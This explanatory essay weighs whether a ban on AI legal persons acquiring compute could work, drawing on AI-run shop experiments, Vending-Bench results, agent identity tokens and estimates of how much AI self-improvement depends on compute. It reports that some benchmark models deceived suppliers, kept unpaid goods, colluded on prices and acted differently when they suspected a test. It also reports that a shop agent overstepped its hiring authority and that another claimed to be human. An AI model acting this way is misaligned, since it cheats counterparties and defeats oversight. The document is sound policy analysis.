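In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the model's instructions, under which it was "the owner of a vending machine", should buy stock from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Legally, the model owned nothing, so the stock must have belonged to one of the companies. The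 model could research products and set prices, but its email system was simulated, according to The Decoder.

The shop lost money in its first phase. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results from a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent reliably found goods and set profitable prices, weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Newer models were part of the reason, but Anthropic also gave the agent a web browser and a record of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

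The agent still couldn't pay for anything. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would have to check with a human before each purchase.

The shopkeeper also made legal mistakes. An engineer offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and a second agent, acting as chief executive, proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about it. The shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone, but it tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. An agent could also breach a compute ban through ignorance, which is a good reason to make sellers check too.

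Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters also persuaded it to give away its stock.

### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which makes it easier to compare models. It gives a model a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. The table combines results from September 2026 with earlier ones from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

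| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** (earlier) | $3,591 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | $15,515 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (earlier) | $8,017 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 |
| **Gemini 3** (earlier) | $5,478 |
| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 |

OpenAI's best score on Vending-Bench 2 has more than quadrupled since GPT-5.2, although newer models don't always do better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times the best score.

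Some of the models cheated their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A chip seller therefore shouldn't rely on a buyer's statement that it isn't an AI.

In a competitive version of the simulation, rival agents could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, but that GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. Agents with different owners might similarly agree to split a forbidden order among themselves, though they might not keep the agreement.

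These results are weaker evidence about real purchases, because a model may realise that the suppliers are fictional. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. A model that suspects it is being tested might earn less than it would in a real business and might also be more willing to lie.

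### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna that runs on Claude. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, stock, pricing and dealings with suppliers among Luna's responsibilities, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* also lists supplier contracts.

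Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes how Luna stocked games, tote bags and books about AI, and ordered too many candles. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions mistakes in the staff schedule. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

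Andon Market's archived website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and Luna as its owner. But Luna couldn't sign the three-year lease, so the founders of Andon Labs did. One of them, Lukas Petersson, said that Luna otherwise had full autonomy, but Moneywise reports that the company's staff approve significant purchases, and SFGate's reporter wrote that humans rubber-stamp every decision.

Luna's first dismissal of an employee also depended on people. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

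Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and then handed the business over to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In these businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing and logistics (Fortune, 2026), so the agent that places an order may not be the one that decided on it.

### Where the agents still needed people

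| Step | Office shop, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding suppliers and agreeing prices** | Agent | Agent |
| **Paying** | Agent had to ask a human | Agent, with human approval for large purchases |
| **Signing a lease** | Not needed | Founders |
| **Handling goods** | Humans | Humans |

Opening accounts was another obstacle. In a post on the shop's blog, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists the bank account, purchasing and hiring among the things it controls, but says it can't create some of the accounts it needs.

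Most of these obstacles would matter less for an AI legal person that wanted compute. It could sign contracts in its own name, and it could rent chips online without having to stock shelves or handle deliveries. Companies choose whether to require approval for payments, and an agent is able to pay without it. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a service that gives agents email, phone, banking and computing tools to run other people's businesses.

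Money is a bigger obstacle at present. At about $3.16 an hour for an H100, Luna's original $100,000 would have paid for roughly 32,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. Researchers also run controlled tests of whether models could obtain computing resources on their own, but tests with simulated suppliers can't show how a real one would respond.

### The algorithmic corporation

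A seller can obey a ban on AI buyers only if it can recognise them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a kind of company that would make this possible. Goldstein and Salib also wrote the main argument for giving AI systems property rights.

The paper starts with the problem of identifying which AI did something. An agent can copy itself 17 times, hire agents built on other companies' models, and delete all of them an hour later. The law needs to connect each action to a responsible human, which the paper calls "thin" identity. It also needs to identify groups of AI systems that pursue the same goals ("thick" identity), because punishing one system doesn't deter another that loses nothing from the punishment.

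Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like the company that Delaware is considering, an A-corp is a legal person with human owners and an AI manager. Its owners' names would be public, and it would have a unique number and a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures nobody can forge.

The AI manager holds the key and can use it to issue *tokens*, signed permissions that let other agents do specific things for the A-corp, such as reading emails or spending up to $100. The manager can revoke a token at any time. Anything done with a valid token legally counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp can't blame a rogue agent.

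A public registry would list every A-corp, along with the code needed to check its signatures. Web browsers already check websites' identities in a similar way, billions of times a day. The registry could also record what each agent may buy, how much it may spend and when its permission ends.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to own compute, and they rely on the threat of losing resources to make AI managers obey the law. A ban on owning chips would weaken that incentive only slightly, because a manager that had to rent chips would still need the A-corp's money.

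### How a token could stop a chip order

Suppose an A-corp runs a print shop, and its purchasing agent has a token for office equipment worth up to $10,000 an order. The agent tries to buy an RTX 4090 gaming card for $1,599. The seller's software checks the registry and confirms that the signature is genuine. The price is within the limit and the token hasn't expired. But the seller's catalogue marks the card as a listed chip, which the token doesn't cover, so the software rejects the order.

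The AI manager could issue a new token that covers chips, so this isn't yet a ban. To make it one, the registry would have to attach the restriction to the A-corp itself, so that even an order signed with the manager's key would fail. Sellers would also have to label their products correctly.

A token alone can't enforce a limit on total computing power. If the law let an AI legal person own chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 200,000, it could legally own at most 12 H100s, which add up to about 189,600. But it could still buy 12 from each of two sellers, because each order on its own would be under the limit. To prevent this, sellers would have to report each sale to the registry before delivery, and the registry would have to keep a running total.

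An owner could also set up 100 A-corps and acquire 1,200 H100s. Arbel and colleagues think that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage people from creating huge numbers of A-corps. These seem unlikely to discourage a rich owner. But the registry would know who owned each A-corp, so it could apply one limit to all of an owner's A-corps combined.

### Identity in today's payment standards

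Technology and payment companies have begun to build parts of this system. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are instructions that the customer signs digitally and that can include conditions such as a maximum price. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released that month, gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests to a shop. Coinbase's x402, released in May 2025, lets software pay for online services from a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account.

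| Scheme | What the seller can check | What limits the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **Google** | The customer's signed instructions | Conditions the customer sets |
| **OpenAI and Stripe** | The payment token | Seller, amount and expiry date |
| **Visa** | The agent's signature, against a directory of approved agents | The card's usual limits |
| **Coinbase** | A signature from the wallet | The money in the wallet |
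| **A-corp** | The A-corp's signature, against a public registry | Type of asset, amount, market and date |

The existing schemes, except for Coinbase's, mostly assume that an agent is shopping for a human or company that has an account. Their designers wanted to prevent fraud and settle payment disputes, not to tell a seller whether the law bars the buyer from owning a chip. Visa's directory would probably be the easiest to adapt, because it already identifies agents to shops. Coinbase's scheme would be the hardest to reconcile with a ban on renting compute, because it suits services sold online, including computing time, and the payment itself identifies only a wallet.

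### Buyers who show no token

An agent doesn't have to show any of these credentials, which is their main weakness. When Luna pays with the company's credit card, the supplier sees an ordinary business customer. An AI legal person that ordered chips through a human's account would also look like an ordinary customer, whether the human was a knowing stand-in or had just given an assistant the password.

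Arbel and colleagues argue that sellers would prefer registered buyers, because a seller could sue an A-corp but not an anonymous agent. They expect this to make it hard for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control to buy compute. The argument is weaker when the agent uses a human's account, because the seller can sue the account holder. A cloud company that charges in advance also has little reason to care whom it could sue. Arbel and colleagues concede that market pressure won't be enough, partly because agents may lie about their identity. They say the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps.

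Such a law would bind the agents, but if sellers treat every buyer without a token as human, an AI legal person can avoid the ban by leaving its token out. For large orders of AI chips, the law could instead require every buyer to present a credential and name a human who confirms, under penalty, who will own and control the chips. Few companies place orders of that size, so the burden would be small. Applying the same rule to single gaming cards would burden millions of ordinary customers, so the ban would probably remain easy to evade for small purchases.

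## Measurements of how far AI self-improvement depends on compute

Even if every seller could recognise an AI buyer, a limit on compute would stop an AI system from improving itself only if the system needed more compute to improve. Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure how much compute matters, and their answers depend heavily on what the compute is for.

### Training, experiments and copies

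An AI system could use compute in three ways to build a more capable successor. It could train the new model. It could run experiments to test ideas for better training methods, usually by training smaller models and comparing the results. It could also run more copies of an existing model to do research work, such as coming up with ideas, writing code and interpreting results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these as a separate possible bottleneck, along with human labour for any research tasks that AI can't do.

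A cap on compute could easily rule out a training run of 10^26 operations and still allow an AI system to run a few copies of itself and many small experiments. How much the system could achieve with those depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

### Can research labour replace compute?

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A lab that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only 0.5% more if it is 0.5, because compute is then a poor replacement for people.

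The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, which sets the pace of progress. K is research compute, L is research labour, a is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity.

Suppose compute stays at 1, the weights are equal, and labour rises from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and F rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), so the pace about doubles. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and F rises from 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, so the pace increases about 30-fold.

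| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **0.7** | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| **1** | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| **2** | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and fixed compute limits how fast research can go. If it is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and there is no such limit. A system that has reached the limit can keep improving at that speed, so even in the first row a cap on compute would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

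### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which implies that they are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion than the change in relative prices.

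The second estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the second measures a lab's research compute by how many *near-frontier experiments* it would allow, meaning runs as large as a leading model's training run. If the price of an operation halves while leading training runs become ten times larger, one such experiment costs five times as much. The price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do with something they can't replace.

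Neither version is clearly right. The first is based on somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the leading models shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't very stable either. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, though this is within the margin of error. They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, which seems generous in this case.

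### A software-only intelligence explosion

The elasticity matters most in the debate over a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software speeds up the next improvement, and progress keeps accelerating on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could happen. They recognise that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of compute, but think researchers could work around both problems.

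Whitfill and Wu find that if labour and compute are substitutes, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the two are complements, an explosion would require each advance to make the next so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The research group Epoch AI has objected that the inputs to AI research may well be complements, as they often are elsewhere in the economy. It pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this objection and works out that, with slightly rounded figures, it implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced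 AI, gives several reasons to expect a much higher ceiling:

- Manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.
- The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more.
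- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips.
- There are several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

A sceptic could object to the third point that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments has fallen sharply over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good argument against near-frontier experiments being essential. But labs' total research compute grew enormously over the same years, so the argument doesn't show how much progress labs would have made with a fixed amount of compute.

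The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, lowering that weight from 50% to 30% raises the ceiling from 5 to about 17.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 30 times today's pace or higher. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. These are informed guesses, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still calls growth in compute "the key to AI progress".

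For a ban on AI legal persons acquiring compute, much of this disagreement is about degree. If the ban is meant to prevent self-improvement, even a sixfold increase in the pace of progress on the same chips would be a serious failure.

### How fast the need for compute is falling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have no tests in common. It estimates that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability level by a factor of about six each year.

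The cost of running models has fallen too, often faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. These figures reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms.

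Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms now matter more than the size of the training run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if labs find better algorithms by running many experiments. In that case, a cap that only prevented large training runs would miss much of the compute that contributes to AI progress.

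### Thresholds that lose force

If the sixfold estimate is right and the rate continues, any fixed limit on compute will allow a much more capable model each year. The table starts with a model trained with 10^26 operations and shows what it would take to match it later, at the same rental price of $3.16 an hour for an H100.

| Years later | Operations | H100-hours | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
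| **0** | 10^26 | 70 million | $222 million |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 million | $37 million |
| **2** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2 million | $6 million |
| **3** | 4.6 × 10^23 | 330,000 | $1 million |

An allowance of 1 million H100-hours a year is far too small for this run today but would be enough in less than two and a half years. A cap on ownership equal to 12 H100s would let an AI legal person run one copy of a model like DeepSeek-V3. In about three and a half years, that much hardware would be enough to complete the run within a year.

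Anthropic has already asked for a lower compute threshold in ordinary AI regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported a California safety law, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher figure could miss some highly capable models. At a sixfold annual improvement, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

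Lawmakers could make a compute limit fall automatically every year, but they would have to choose the rate. After three years, a limit cut to a third each year would be eight times as high as one cut to a sixth. The limit must also leave an AI legal person enough compute to run. That should become easier as models need less compute, but a cut based on the average improvement could still shut down a system whose own software hadn't improved.

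Another option is to limit what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs wouldn't cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. If such a limit applied to an AI legal person, someone else would also have to test its models, since the AI would have a reason to report a worse score.

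A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time at restricting how many copies an AI legal person can run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and connections, which a limit on operations per second doesn't cover. An AI legal person could therefore run more copies without exceeding its limit by replacing old chips with new ones rated for the same number of operations per second.

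An AI system might not need to train a successor. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones. The system could download one of these models onto hardware that no practical ban would cover. The downloaded model might have different goals, though, and changing them would take some further training.

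### Improvements that work only at scale

The table may overstate what an AI system will be able to do with little compute, because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a new model design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

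An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues used small experiments and a survey of other work to account for this improvement, but these could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining improvement that they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

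Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplying the two gains gives about a 44-fold improvement in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would be almost seven years before the 10^26 run fit within the allowance of 1 million H100-hours, instead of less than two and a half.

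The slower rate isn't a safe basis for setting a limit. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and left out reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot since 2024. Running 12 H100s for a year would also provide about 15,000 times their largest compute budget. Their finding about data is a further problem for a compute ban, because anyone can copy a good public dataset without buying chips.

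Davidson thinks scale-dependent algorithms only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. Labs probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs hardly grow in that time, so little of the measured gain comes from larger scale. This argument is reasonable for a leading lab, but an AI legal person under a strict compute cap would work at a far smaller scale, where the lab's best ideas might help it much less.

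### AI research inside the labs

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

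Claude's judgement about research has also improved. In an internal experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether help from AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4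 times when it included other labs' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the test results.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, that takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the true figure may now be about ten times, because the easiest ideas are gone.

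But Anthropic was also buying more compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast.

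Another possible explanation is that Anthropic just made the same improvement as OpenAI, a year later. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer.

Outsiders can't easily determine how far AI self-improvement depends on compute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging a compute ban.

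Claude helps to build more capable models without owning, renting or buying anything. Anthropic pays for the chips, so a ban on AI legal persons acquiring certain classes of assets would not apply. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems take over the whole process and only compute limits the pace. The lab could legally supply that compute. A duty not to self-improve without human oversight, like the one Salib and Goldstein suggest, would come closer to covering this, but only if it also applied to AI systems that aren't legal persons.

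Limits on how labs use their compute would apply whether humans or AIs did the research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing by purpose. In their illustration, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

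Someone would have to define which research improves capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that includes some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI. It treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible if compute is the bottleneck but much less so if good ideas can replace experiments.

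### From a lab to an independent AI system

The labs in these studies bought more compute and more research labour, so the studies can't directly show what would happen if compute were capped while labour grew. Whitfill and Wu's data also end in 2024, when people still did nearly all the research.

An AI system working alone would differ from a lab in a way that makes a cap more effective. A lab's human researchers can keep thinking if it loses its chips, but an AI system's research labour comes from running copies of itself, which use compute that it could otherwise spend on experiments. Suppose a system has 1,000 times less compute than a lab. With equal weights, the production function gives these results:

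| Research labour | Slower if elasticity is 0.5 | Slower if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the lab's** | About 500 times | About 4 times |
| **Also 1,000 times less** | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The second row is closer to an isolated AI system's position, and the elasticity makes no difference there. A strict cap on compute could therefore hold such a system back even if compute and labour are good substitutes in a lab. More efficient software would still let the system run more copies on the same chips, but its progress would start very slowly.

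An AI legal person wouldn't be isolated, though, because the point of giving it rights is to let it trade. It could hire human researchers or pay for other models' answers, adding labour without using its own chips, which would move it toward the first row. It could also use methods that labs publish without repeating the experiments behind them. How much it would gain from outside help depends on how well it manages people, how much it earns and how much labs keep secret. Data on labs' spending don't measure any of these for an AI system.
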